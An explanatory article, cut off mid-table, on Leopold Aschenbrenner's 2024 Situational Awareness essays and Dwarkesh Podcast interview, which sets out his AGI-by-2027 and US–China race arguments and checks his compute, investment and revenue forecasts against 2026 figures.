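# Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview and the idea of a US–China race to AGI

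## What were the interview and the essay series, and who was Leopold Aschenbrenner?

On 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a series of essays on the near future of artificial intelligence. He was a 22-year-old researcher whom OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had fired that April. The same day, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with him lasting about four and a half hours. In both works Aschenbrenner forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI able to do the work of an AI researcher or any other remote worker, by about 2027. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, would follow soon afterwards. Throughout both works he used the race framing, the view that the United States and China are competing to build AGI first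 and that the winner gains decisive national power.

Pilots and soldiers use "situational awareness" to mean knowing what is going on around them. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner reserved the phrase for perhaps a few hundred people, including himself, who he thought could see what was coming. He placed most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories.

### Berlin, Columbia, FTX, OpenAI

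Most details of Aschenbrenner's early life come from his own account in the interview. He grew up in Berlin and disliked his German state school, where he says teachers resented pupils who wanted to learn more. He skipped several grades, eventually persuaded his parents to let him go, and left for Columbia University in New York at fifteen. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* gives the same outline, reporting that he graduated in 2021, aged nineteen, as valedictorian, the student the faculty choose from among those with the highest grades.

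Aschenbrenner took degrees in mathematics, statistics and economics, but the courses he praises are in history and strategy, including Richard Betts's class on war and peace and classes taught by Adam Tooze, a historian of the Nazi war economy. In the interview he argues from the Berlin crises, German rearmament and the Manhattan Project at least as readily as from computer science. At seventeen he wrote a paper on economic growth and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The economist Tyler Cowen told Patel that the paper would have impressed him as an MIT dissertation. Cowen also talked Aschenbrenner out of graduate school. Aschenbrenner says he is in some sense still doing economics, looking for straight lines on logarithmic plots and asking what follows if they continue, which fairly describes how he forecasts in the essays.

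After doing research at Oxford and elsewhere, Aschenbrenner joined the FTX Future Fund in 2022. (Patel says in the interview that he was 18 at the time, which cannot be right if he graduated at 19 the year before.) Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the foundation, and its team of four expected to give away billions of dollars. In November 2022 FTX turned out to be a fraud and the foundation collapsed within a day. Aschenbrenner says he had no idea of the fraud. He says he did know that Bankman-Fried was narcissistic, reckless and impatient with disagreement, but excused this because of Bankman-Fried's success. He does not connect the episode with his later argument that trusting a private chief executive with superintelligence would be a "radical bet", though it seems relevant.

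In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which worked on ways to control AI smarter than humans. OpenAI and its rivals steer their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. This method fails when people can no longer judge the output, such as a million lines of intricate code, and the team's job was to find a replacement. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for what it described as leaking, a charge he disputes. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the team dissolved. By June Aschenbrenner was setting up an investment firm to bet on AGI.

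### The series and the interview

The series is 165 pages long, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) puts it at about 50,000 words. It has an introduction and five chapters, the third of which consists of four essays on separate challenges. Aschenbrenner (2024) devotes almost a quarter of the PDF version to the first chapter, on how soon AGI will come. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", which readers have to take on trust. Axios cautioned that much of the work is speculation and projection, but called it a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying to one another. Aschenbrenner dedicated the series to Sutskever.

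Patel already knew Aschenbrenner. Patel had come to the United States from India as a child, got a green card a few months before he would have lost his place in the queue at 21, and decided to try podcasting after college. A grant of about $20,000 from the Future Fund, Aschenbrenner's employer, supported him for the first six months. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the published transcript of the interview, Patel introduces his guest as a friend. He says that Aschenbrenner and two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, taught him much of what he knows about AI, and that Aschenbrenner was probably the most important of them. The group met over dinner before Patel's interviews to work out what he should ask. The interview is therefore a conversation between friends who had already discussed most of the material, and nobody from OpenAI was there to answer. Patel still disagreed with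 Aschenbrenner about a good deal and pressed him on it for hours.

They probably recorded it in late May, since Patel speaks of Sutskever's and Leike's departures as the previous week's news. The matter of the two works overlaps heavily, in a different order:

| Chapter of the series | Subject | Time in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| I. From GPT-4 to AGI | Why AGI by 2027 is plausible | 0:07–0:20, 3:02–3:10 |
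| II. From AGI to Superintelligence | AI systems doing AI research | 2:45–3:25 |
| IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster | Money, chips and electricity | 0:01–0:07, 0:40–0:57 |
| IIIb. Lock Down the Labs | Espionage | 0:57–1:17 |
| IIIc. Superalignment | Controlling AI smarter than humans | 3:25–3:41 |
| IIId. The Free World Must Prevail | Competition with China | 0:20–0:40, 1:17–1:31 |
| IV. The Project | A government AGI programme | 1:31–2:12 |
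| V. Parting Thoughts | What follows if he is right | No segment of its own |

The interview covers its topics in a different order from the essays, which matters to anyone who only listens. The essays make the case for a sudden leap from AGI to superintelligence second, before the geopolitics that depends on it. In the interview, China and the government programme take up most of the first two hours, and Patel does not say he is "skeptical" of the leap until 2:45.

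Well over an hour of the conversation is about subjects the series doesn't cover: Aschenbrenner's youth, Patel's immigration story, the investment firm, the lessons of the Second World War and, at the end, Frederick the Great. Aschenbrenner spends about fifteen minutes on his firing from OpenAI, while in the series' introduction he mentions only that he used to work there.

In the interview, Aschenbrenner also explains why dictatorship feels close to him. His mother came from East Germany and his father from the West, and they met shortly after the Wall fell. His great-grandmother (born 1934) lived through the Nazi years, saw the firebombing of Dresden from a cottage in the country, and then spent most of her life under the East German regime. She told him about the Soviet tanks that came to put down the popular uprising of June 1953 (he dates it to 1954). The Stasi, the East German secret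 police, imprisoned her son after he tried to ride a motorcycle across the border. She was nearly sixty before she lived in a free country. She helped raise Aschenbrenner, and above all she wanted him to stay out of politics.

He uses this story to argue that superintelligence would let dictators hold on to power. Dictatorships have ended, he says, because soldiers refused orders, people rose up, or a doubter such as Gorbachev reached the top. A ruler with superintelligence could prevent all three with a perfectly loyal army, reliable lie detection and surveillance of everyone. The family history explains why he takes the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence that the technology would work that way, and it concerns East Germany rather than China. Later in the interview he admits that China is "impenetrable" to him, that he has little sense of what its people or its elite think, and that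 he is very unsure how seriously its government takes AGI.

### Five claims in a chain

A modern AI model consists of numbers, called model weights, which a training run adjusts little by little until the model gets good at its task, at first mostly predicting text. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training. A company supplies it by building a cluster, a large group of AI chips running together, and people in the industry give a cluster's size in chips, dollars or electric power. Aschenbrenner repeated a rumour that the cluster that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had about 25,000 chips, which he put at roughly $500 million and 10 megawatts.

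Aschenbrenner argues that AGI is near and that AI will then speed up AI research, making progress so fast that a short lead will decide national power. He also argues that the laboratories cannot keep their secrets, which puts any American lead at risk. He concludes that the state will take charge.

A chain of claims like this is less likely to be true than any single claim in it. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would be true about one time in three. Patel worried about this even within the technical part, where he saw too many arguments from first principles "stacked on top of each other". Aschenbrenner says there are many ways his story could be wrong. He calls it the modal story, meaning the most likely single version of the decade, which can still be more likely false than true.

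Aschenbrenner inferred from trends that AGI was near. He compared GPT-2, which could barely string sentences together, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, released four years later, to a bright high-school student. Over those four years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. An OOM is a factor of ten, so half of one is a factor of about 3.2. Better algorithms added about the same amount of growth. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grew about tenfold a year, and he expected the same rate to bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing limits on a trained model, for example by letting it reason at length or use tools. Patel replied that no model of the past year had clearly surpassed GPT-4, and asked where developers would get the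 data to train a model to be a good colleague. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that laboratories were running out of internet text and that AI might stagnate if they found no substitute.

Of his two descriptions of AGI, doing an AI researcher's job is narrower than doing any job that a person can do from home, and his next claim depends only on the narrower one. He tells Patel that at first it does not matter if such a system cannot flip a burger, as long as it can improve algorithms. The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* opens with a 1965 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good argues that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could design an even better one. Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of automated researchers doing a decade's work on algorithms in a year or less. Patel points out that the world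 has perhaps a hundred times as many researchers as a century ago, but progress is not a hundred times as fast.

If the speed-up happens, a rival one year behind may be a generation behind in weapons. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* opens with the claim that superintelligence will give a "decisive economic and military advantage", followed by an epigraph from Winston Churchill's essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?". In the interview, Aschenbrenner compared this advantage to the Western coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. He said the coalition had a technological lead of twenty to thirty years and killed a hundred enemies for each of its own dead. Patel doubted that the gap would be that wide, because inventors often reach the same result at about the same time.

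Theft could close the gap, however wide it was. Aschenbrenner distinguishes stealing the weights, which would give the thief the finished system and matters most once AGI exists, from stealing algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. He says people underrated the secrets in 2024, and that a few years' lead in methods could be worth as much as a cluster ten to a hundred times bigger. He thought both kinds of theft were "extremely easy" at the laboratories of the time. Unlike the other claims in his chain of argument, this one does not depend on the rest, since a company with valuable secrets and poor security has a problem even if superintelligence never comes.

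He concluded from this that the US government would step in, and that by 2027 or 2028 it would have some form of state AGI programme, which he named The Project. Readers have tended to state the prediction more strongly than he did. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the government will nationalise AGI research outright, and infers that much of the current work on regulating AI companies misses the point. In the interview he allows for forms ranging from nationalisation to something like a defence contract, and says the likely one is a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies. He presents this mainly as a forecast and says he has "very mixed feelings" about it, but he defends it for forty minutes against Patel, who would rather see several private companies release their systems widely. By the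 end of that exchange Patel describes himself as "somewhat on the way there".

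## How did he arrive at AGI by 2027 and a trillion-dollar cluster, and how have the forecasts held up?

Aschenbrenner arrived at 2027 by "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude), assuming that language models would keep improving with effective compute as steadily as they had before. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he adds up the factors of ten in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, then estimates how many more to expect by the end of 2027.

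### Counting the OOMs

Raw computation is the easiest part to count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetical operations to train GPT-2, about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner puts the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3.5 to 4 OOMs over four years. That is nearly one OOM a year, about twice the roughly fifteen-year average of half an OOM a year that he projects forward. He treats the faster growth as a one-off because OpenAI could move from a small experiment to a whole existing data centre for GPT-3, but each later model needs a new and bigger cluster. He therefore expects 2 more OOMs of compute in the four years after GPT-4, or 3 if somebody builds a cluster costing $100 billion or more.

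Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. The best data come from image recognition, where the compute needed fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch found a similar rate for language models, with wider uncertainty. Since the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods, Aschenbrenner also looked at prices. OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at its launch as it had for GPT-3. He calculated that the cost of solving half the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, had fallen almost a thousandfold in under two years, though the two estimates in his footnotes, 20-fold and 30-fold, multiply to 600. These are costs of running a model rather than training one, and he concedes that the two may not fall together.

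| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute, total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

The two trends, each half an OOM a year, add up to 4 OOMs in four years. His best guess is 5, or the 100,000-fold increase he headlines, which requires compute to grow at the top of his range. On trend alone, the second jump in effective compute would be smaller than the first, so his forecast depends heavily on unhobbling, which he could not measure in OOMs.

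Aschenbrenner did have some measurements of unhobbling. In OpenAI's InstructGPT research, people rated a small model trained on human feedback as highly as a model more than a hundred times its size without that training. Prompting a model to write out its steps before answering improved its results on mathematical problems more than a tenfold increase in compute would. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested the same underlying GPT-4 on multi-step tasks as its training and tools improved, and its success rate rose from 5 per cent to 20 and then to nearly 40. Aschenbrenner concluded that unhobbling had contributed about as much as the growth in compute or algorithms, though he offered this as a judgement and not a calculation.

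### The drop-in remote worker

He expected these gains to produce what he called a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027. A company would bring in such a system much like a new employee, and it would read internal documents, join calls, and independently complete projects that take weeks. He thought GPT-4 was intelligent enough to do a good part of many office jobs, but that it lacked knowledge of the particular company, could not use a computer as a person does, and could not work on anything for long.

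He had most to say about the last of these. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, then GPT-4, which could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, could do the equivalent of a few minutes' thought. A model that could use several million tokens could do the equivalent of months. That would take 4 OOMs more computation at the time of answering, with no change to the underlying model. To estimate the effect, he used research by Jones (2021) on the board game Hex, in which 1.2 OOMs more computation while playing made up for 1 OOM less in training. At that rate, 4 OOMs more computation when answering would equal a little over 3 OOMs more in training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Hex has fixed rules and a definite winner, unlike most office work, and he made the comparison only conditionally.

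He also expected the remote worker's economic effects to be sudden. Companies have to rebuild their procedures to get much out of a chatbot, and many would still be doing so when a system arrived that needed no rebuilding. For this reason, he tells Patel he is "so bearish" on start-ups selling products built around GPT-4.

Patel asked where developers would find data on office work, such as following a Zoom call or working out from Slack messages what a project is about. Aschenbrenner answered that the model would not need a vast amount of new data. He said it already had most of the ability after the first stage of training and still had to learn only a few habits, such as noticing a mistake, making a plan and criticising a draft. Patel asked why that should be easy when evolution had taken so long to produce deliberate reasoning and few animals have it. Aschenbrenner compared the models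 to students who, by college age, have learned enough to start teaching themselves. He guessed that learning these habits would take between six months and three years.

It took less time than that. OpenAI launched o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, within four months, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a personal blog's scorecard of his predictions, credits him with foreseeing a kind of model that did not yet exist. That is fair, but he had worked at OpenAI until April 2024, and he added a footnote to his complaint that chatbots did not think before they spoke, saying that people were working on it.

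### The data wall

Longer reasoning was also part of his answer to the shortage of internet text, the problem he took most seriously. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, holds about 30 trillion without duplicates. Training on the same text repeatedly helps for a while, but the gains nearly disappear after about sixteen passes.

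He expected the labs to get past this by changing how models learn. During training, a model skims a mathematics textbook once, while a student reads a few pages, thinks, tries the exercises, fails and tries again until the idea makes sense. He wanted models to learn more like the student, and his precedent was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. It first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself.

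In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter objected to this precedent. He pointed out that a program playing Go gets a signal of whether it has won, and that the AlphaGo talk Aschenbrenner cites warns that most language tasks have no such signal. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point in June 2024 in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They expected this kind of practice to work in a few areas, possibly including computer code, but not in open-ended ones such as translation. They also doubted that much text remained to be found. YouTube holds about 150 billion minutes of video, but they estimated that its usable speech comes to far less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta already had.

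Epoch AI was more optimistic about the supply of training data. Its report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, counting images, video and audio. Even the low figure would allow a training run about 3,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

The difficulty did arise. According to *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, three news organisations reported late in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all had trouble with their next models. The laboratories then made much of their progress through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that this kind of training drove the later gains more than raw scale did. Aschenbrenner had identified this solution, but it weakens his method, because progress depended less than he expected on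 the part of the forecast he could count and more on unhobbling, which he could not count.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

In the interview, Aschenbrenner gave the size of the largest training cluster at two-year intervals. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, has the same series. He counts chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time.

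| Year | Compute against the GPT-4 cluster | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The GPT-4 cluster itself | 10,000 | About $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 10 times | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 100 times | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 1,000 times | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 10,000 times | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

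Growth of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year is a factor of ten every two years. Aschenbrenner allows one kilowatt for each H100 equivalent, including cooling and networking. A 100 GW cluster running all year (8,760 hours) would use 876 terawatt-hours. The United States generates about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year, so the cluster would take just under 21 per cent, which matches his "over 20%".

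Cost rises somewhat more slowly than computation. Ten thousand times $500 million is $5 trillion, so to reach $1 trillion he assumed that chips would deliver about 35 per cent more computation per dollar each year, partly offset by the expense of building new power stations. He assumed no similar saving in power, arguing that the easy savings would soon run out and that developers would use any unexpected gain in efficiency to run more computation.

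Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI, and that the trillion-dollar one would be for training and running superintelligence. In the interview, his best guess was that "true AGI" would take a 10 GW cluster, but he projected a cluster of that size for 2028, a year after his headline date for AGI. When Patel asked about the 2027 cluster, Aschenbrenner corrected the year to 2028 and added that "maybe it'll be pulled forward".

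Companies need chips to run models for their customers as well as to train them. He expected total AI investment worldwide to roughly double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, over $1 trillion in 2027 and $8 trillion in 2030. One trillion dollars would be around 3 per cent of American GDP. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at about 0.4 per cent, while British railway investment over the 1840s totalled about 40 per cent of one year's GDP.

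Companies would spend on that scale only if revenue followed. OpenAI's annual revenue had reportedly doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. In the interview, Aschenbrenner supposed that it would reach $10 billion at the end of 2024 and keep doubling at that pace. Revenue would then pass $100 billion in late August 2026, after 3.3 doublings, or about twenty months. He considered $100 billion the point at which AI would become a main business for a company like Google or Microsoft. He imagined Microsoft getting there by selling a $100-a-month AI add-on to a third of its 300 million or more Office subscribers, which would bring in at least $120 billion a year. Patel replied that $100 a month was "a lot", and Aschenbrenner answered that it equalled the cost of only a few hours of an office worker's time.

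Patel pressed Aschenbrenner harder on electricity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told Patel that energy would hold AI back and compared building a gigawatt data centre to building another Three Gorges Dam. Patel asked who could build ten or a hundred times that. Aschenbrenner replied, "10 GW is happening," and pointed to a report that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion cluster. When Patel asked whether that cluster would be 1 GW or 10 GW, Aschenbrenner did not know.

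His fuller answer was natural gas from the Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania, which already produced enough to generate about 150 GW continuously. He estimated that 1,200 new wells would supply a 100 GW cluster and that 40 rigs could drill them in under a year. His own figures for a well's output imply 1,400 to 2,400 wells, depending on the type of power station, and between one and two years of drilling. He thought the turbines would be harder, but reckoned that $100 billion would pay for the plants and that builders could finish the more efficient kind in about two years. He saw climate pledges and slow permits as the real obstacles. He would also have accepted solar, batteries, geothermal and small nuclear reactors, provided the government cleared the way for them.

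### Objections to the straight lines

Narayanan and Kapoor had drafted most of their post before the series appeared, but they named Aschenbrenner's essay in it and called his case an exercise in extending trend lines. They argued that people misread the "scaling laws" behind such forecasts. These laws describe how accurately a model predicts the next word as it grows, but users care about new abilities, and no comparable law governs when those appear. Aschenbrenner addresses this objection in his footnotes, arguing that scores on practical tests also climb smoothly if one chooses the right scale. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a scale may exist but say it is hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

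Their other argument is harder to answer. Nobody can tell from a rising line that it is about to flatten. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and stopped in the 2000s, and airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, in both cases largely because manufacturers no longer found the next increase worth paying for. Aschenbrenner puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a decade-long trend will suddenly halt. But he has no theory of when his trends will end beyond the limits on money, chips and talent that he expects around 2030, so his confidence about the years before then comes from the past record alone. (The newsletter's stronger claim, that scaling alone had "virtually no chance" of leading to AGI, doesn't quite meet him, because he never relied on scaling alone.)

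Some of the 2024 criticism has held up poorly. Kannegieter wrote that language models "can't reason", citing, among other evidence, ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best system then scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a verified score of 97.5 per cent for that model on the original version of the test. His complaint about reliability has held up better. He pointed out that Aschenbrenner uses the word "hallucination", which means something a model confidently makes up, once in 165 pages, although an automated researcher that builds on its own hallucinations would soon be worthless. He also objected to comparing models with schoolchildren on one scale, since GPT-4 could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter and still invent court cases for a legal brief.

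A columnist whose piece Portside reposted thought that people expecting AGI within a few years were overstating their case, but that sceptics should also be less sure of their scepticism, given their mixed record.

### What had come true by late 2026

The reasoning models came first, and earlier than he had expected. Models next beat the science test he had singled out, GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60 per cent on it and specialists with doctorates about 80. He expected models to beat the test within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists scores, as of May 2026, of 88.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 94.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

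His forecast of 1 GW for the largest cluster of 2026 was also close. Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put the largest data centre operating that September, Colossus 2, at about 946 MW. The comparison slightly favours him, because he was forecasting a training cluster and a data centre's owner may use some of its capacity to serve customers.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of about $500 billion in AI investment worldwide in 2026 was too low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expected to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion that year. They spent more than $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year before. Their total includes Amazon's warehouses and other investment unrelated to AI, but it leaves out every other company and government.

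He was also right that finding power would hold builders back. In 2024 he said that the people planning clusters worried more about power than about money or chips. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that waiting times for large gas turbines have since reached six years, and that Meta has ordered ten gas plants for its planned Hyperion site in Louisiana. The blog overstates his claim when it credits him with saying that gas was the only way to power the biggest clusters.

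### Revenue, a few months late

Revenue grew about as fast as he predicted but started from a lower point. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and passed $20 billion in 2025. The company therefore reached the $10 billion he forecast later than he expected.

By 2026 the better test was Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. His projection for the end of October was about $127 billion, which puts Anthropic roughly four months behind. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic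 raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026), a Romanian summary of CNBC's reporting. But 47 per cent a quarter still doubles revenue within six months, as he assumed. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI was near $70 billion.

However, he had imagined an established giant passing the mark, and the evidence for that is weaker. Google's managers admit that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language report that draws on the Financial Times. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Microsoft's commercial Office business grew by 17 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, helped by its AI assistant, Copilot. If a third of subscribers had each paid an extra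 $1,200 a year, it would have grown several times as fast.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

His forecast of $1 trillion of AI investment in 2027 looks within reach. LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will invest up to $1,163 billion that year and spend about $163 billion more than they take in. Investors have begun to object. Five big technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). PYMNTS also cites a November survey of fund managers in which 52 per cent expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Among their customers, none of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies between May and July planned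 to reduce the AI budget.

The forecast of a 10 GW cluster in 2028 is more doubtful. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* puts Hyperion at 7.5 GW when complete and a site in the United Arab Emirates at an eventual 5 GW, with 200 MW planned to be ready in the third quarter of 2026. When the largest clusters had around 100,000 chips, the think tank IFP expected, based on companies' plans, that the biggest would need only about 5 GW by 2030. Money may be less of a problem than construction, since Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee.

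A cluster that falls short of 10 GW could still deliver the computation he forecast, because he seems to have overestimated the power needed per unit of computation. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* used newer data and found that a data centre of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than he had estimated.

The same correction matters a good deal for 2030, because 100 GW looks very hard to build. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the three largest makers of gas turbines expect to sell about $100 billion worth over five years, enough for around 100 GW, which one of Aschenbrenner's clusters would use up. The essay asks whether the big cloud companies could pay the manufacturers enough to expand faster. Solar panels or batteries could also supply part of the load. Chips are a smaller obstacle. Epoch's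 estimates of chip production allow training runs between 5,000 and 300,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, and his forecast requires 10,000 times. Somebody may therefore build a cluster that matches his 2030 forecast for computing power but uses well under 100 GW and perhaps costs less than $1 trillion.

### Does any 2026 system meet his definition of AGI?

Aschenbrenner's test for AGI was whether a system could "fully automate my or my friends' job", and he complained that others were watering down the term to mean a very good chatbot.

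The closest measurement is METR's time horizon. METR gives models software tasks, records how long a skilled person needs for each, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4 at three and a half minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, and calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to a fifth. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It gave only a lower bound because its tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

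Sixteen hours is two working days, but the remote worker Aschenbrenner predicted would handle projects lasting weeks. A month of work is about 160 hours, which is ten times as long and would take 3.3 more doublings. At one doubling every four months, a slower pace than METR's 89 days, models would reach that length around the middle of 2027. That is within his deadline, if the trend holds for task lengths nobody has yet measured. Even then, models would succeed only half the time on well-defined tasks that a grader can check, and few employers would accept that failure rate from a researcher.

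Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI cannot yet fully do its researchers' work. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to a regulatory filing in the US described in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Yet the company's headcount had grown by about 170 per cent over the previous year, to roughly 5,300. One would not expect a company to hire so quickly if software could do all of its researchers' work, though the hiring does not prove that Claude falls short. Some of the new staff surely work in sales or support, and a company may well hire more engineers when each of them gets more done.

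Anthropic has also tried to measure the share directly, estimating in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, with people supervising, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they should be treated with caution. If they are accurate, people still led about three quarters of the work at one of the most advanced laboratories, but their share was falling fast.

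No system had met his definition of AGI by late 2026, but his forecast ran to the end of 2027. He also gave a longer deadline. In an addendum titled "It's this decade or bust", he explains that the current pace depends on gains that companies can make only once. They can raise spending from millions of dollars to perhaps a trillion, redesign general-purpose chips for AI, and draw most of the world's technical talent into the field. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the economy and slower hardware improvements allow. He expected progress through the OOMs to become several times slower in the 2030s. If AGI has not arrived within five to ten years of 2024, he wrote, it "might be a long way out".

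## Why would a lead of a year or two decide national power?

Aschenbrenner expects a country that is behind to fare badly because the owners of AGI would use it to improve AI. His security argument depends on how much faster progress would then become, first in AI and afterwards in weapons and industry. If AGI arrived in 2027 and progress instead continued at its usual pace, a country two years behind would have AI that was two years out of date. That would hurt its economy and perhaps its army, but few people would call it a defeat.

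### A hundred million researchers

In a footnote to *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers the chips of 2027 could run. He assumes tens of millions of chips, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's older A100, at about $1 an hour each. At the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so this output would match about 170 million people working day and night. He rounds this up to 200 million, then halves it to 100 million to leave chips free for experiments.

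The estimate assumes that a model good enough to replace a researcher will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. Patel questioned this, calculating that a model could generate the equivalent of an hour of human thought for about ten cents at the prices of the time, but that a model a thousand times more expensive to run would cost about $100 an hour. Aschenbrenner replied that GPT-4 had become cheaper than GPT-3 at its launch, and that better algorithms roughly offset the cost of running bigger models. He said that if he was wrong by a factor of ten, there would still be 10 million researchers.

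*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) supports at least the smaller figure. It estimates that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, while the leading companies employ thousands. The paper's more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

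Aschenbrenner expects a decade of algorithmic progress to happen in a year or less. At the old pace of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, that comes to 5 OOMs. The gain would be about as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but it would start from a system that already matched an expert. He considers a tenfold speed-up cautious, since a leading laboratory had only a few hundred researchers and its workforce would grow by a factor of more than 100,000.

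This first stage happens entirely in software. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can immediately run a better algorithm on its existing chips. The research group Forethought argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress could be especially rapid for this reason.

Aschenbrenner also gives a slower timetable, in case the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate:

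| Years | What AI does in AI research | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
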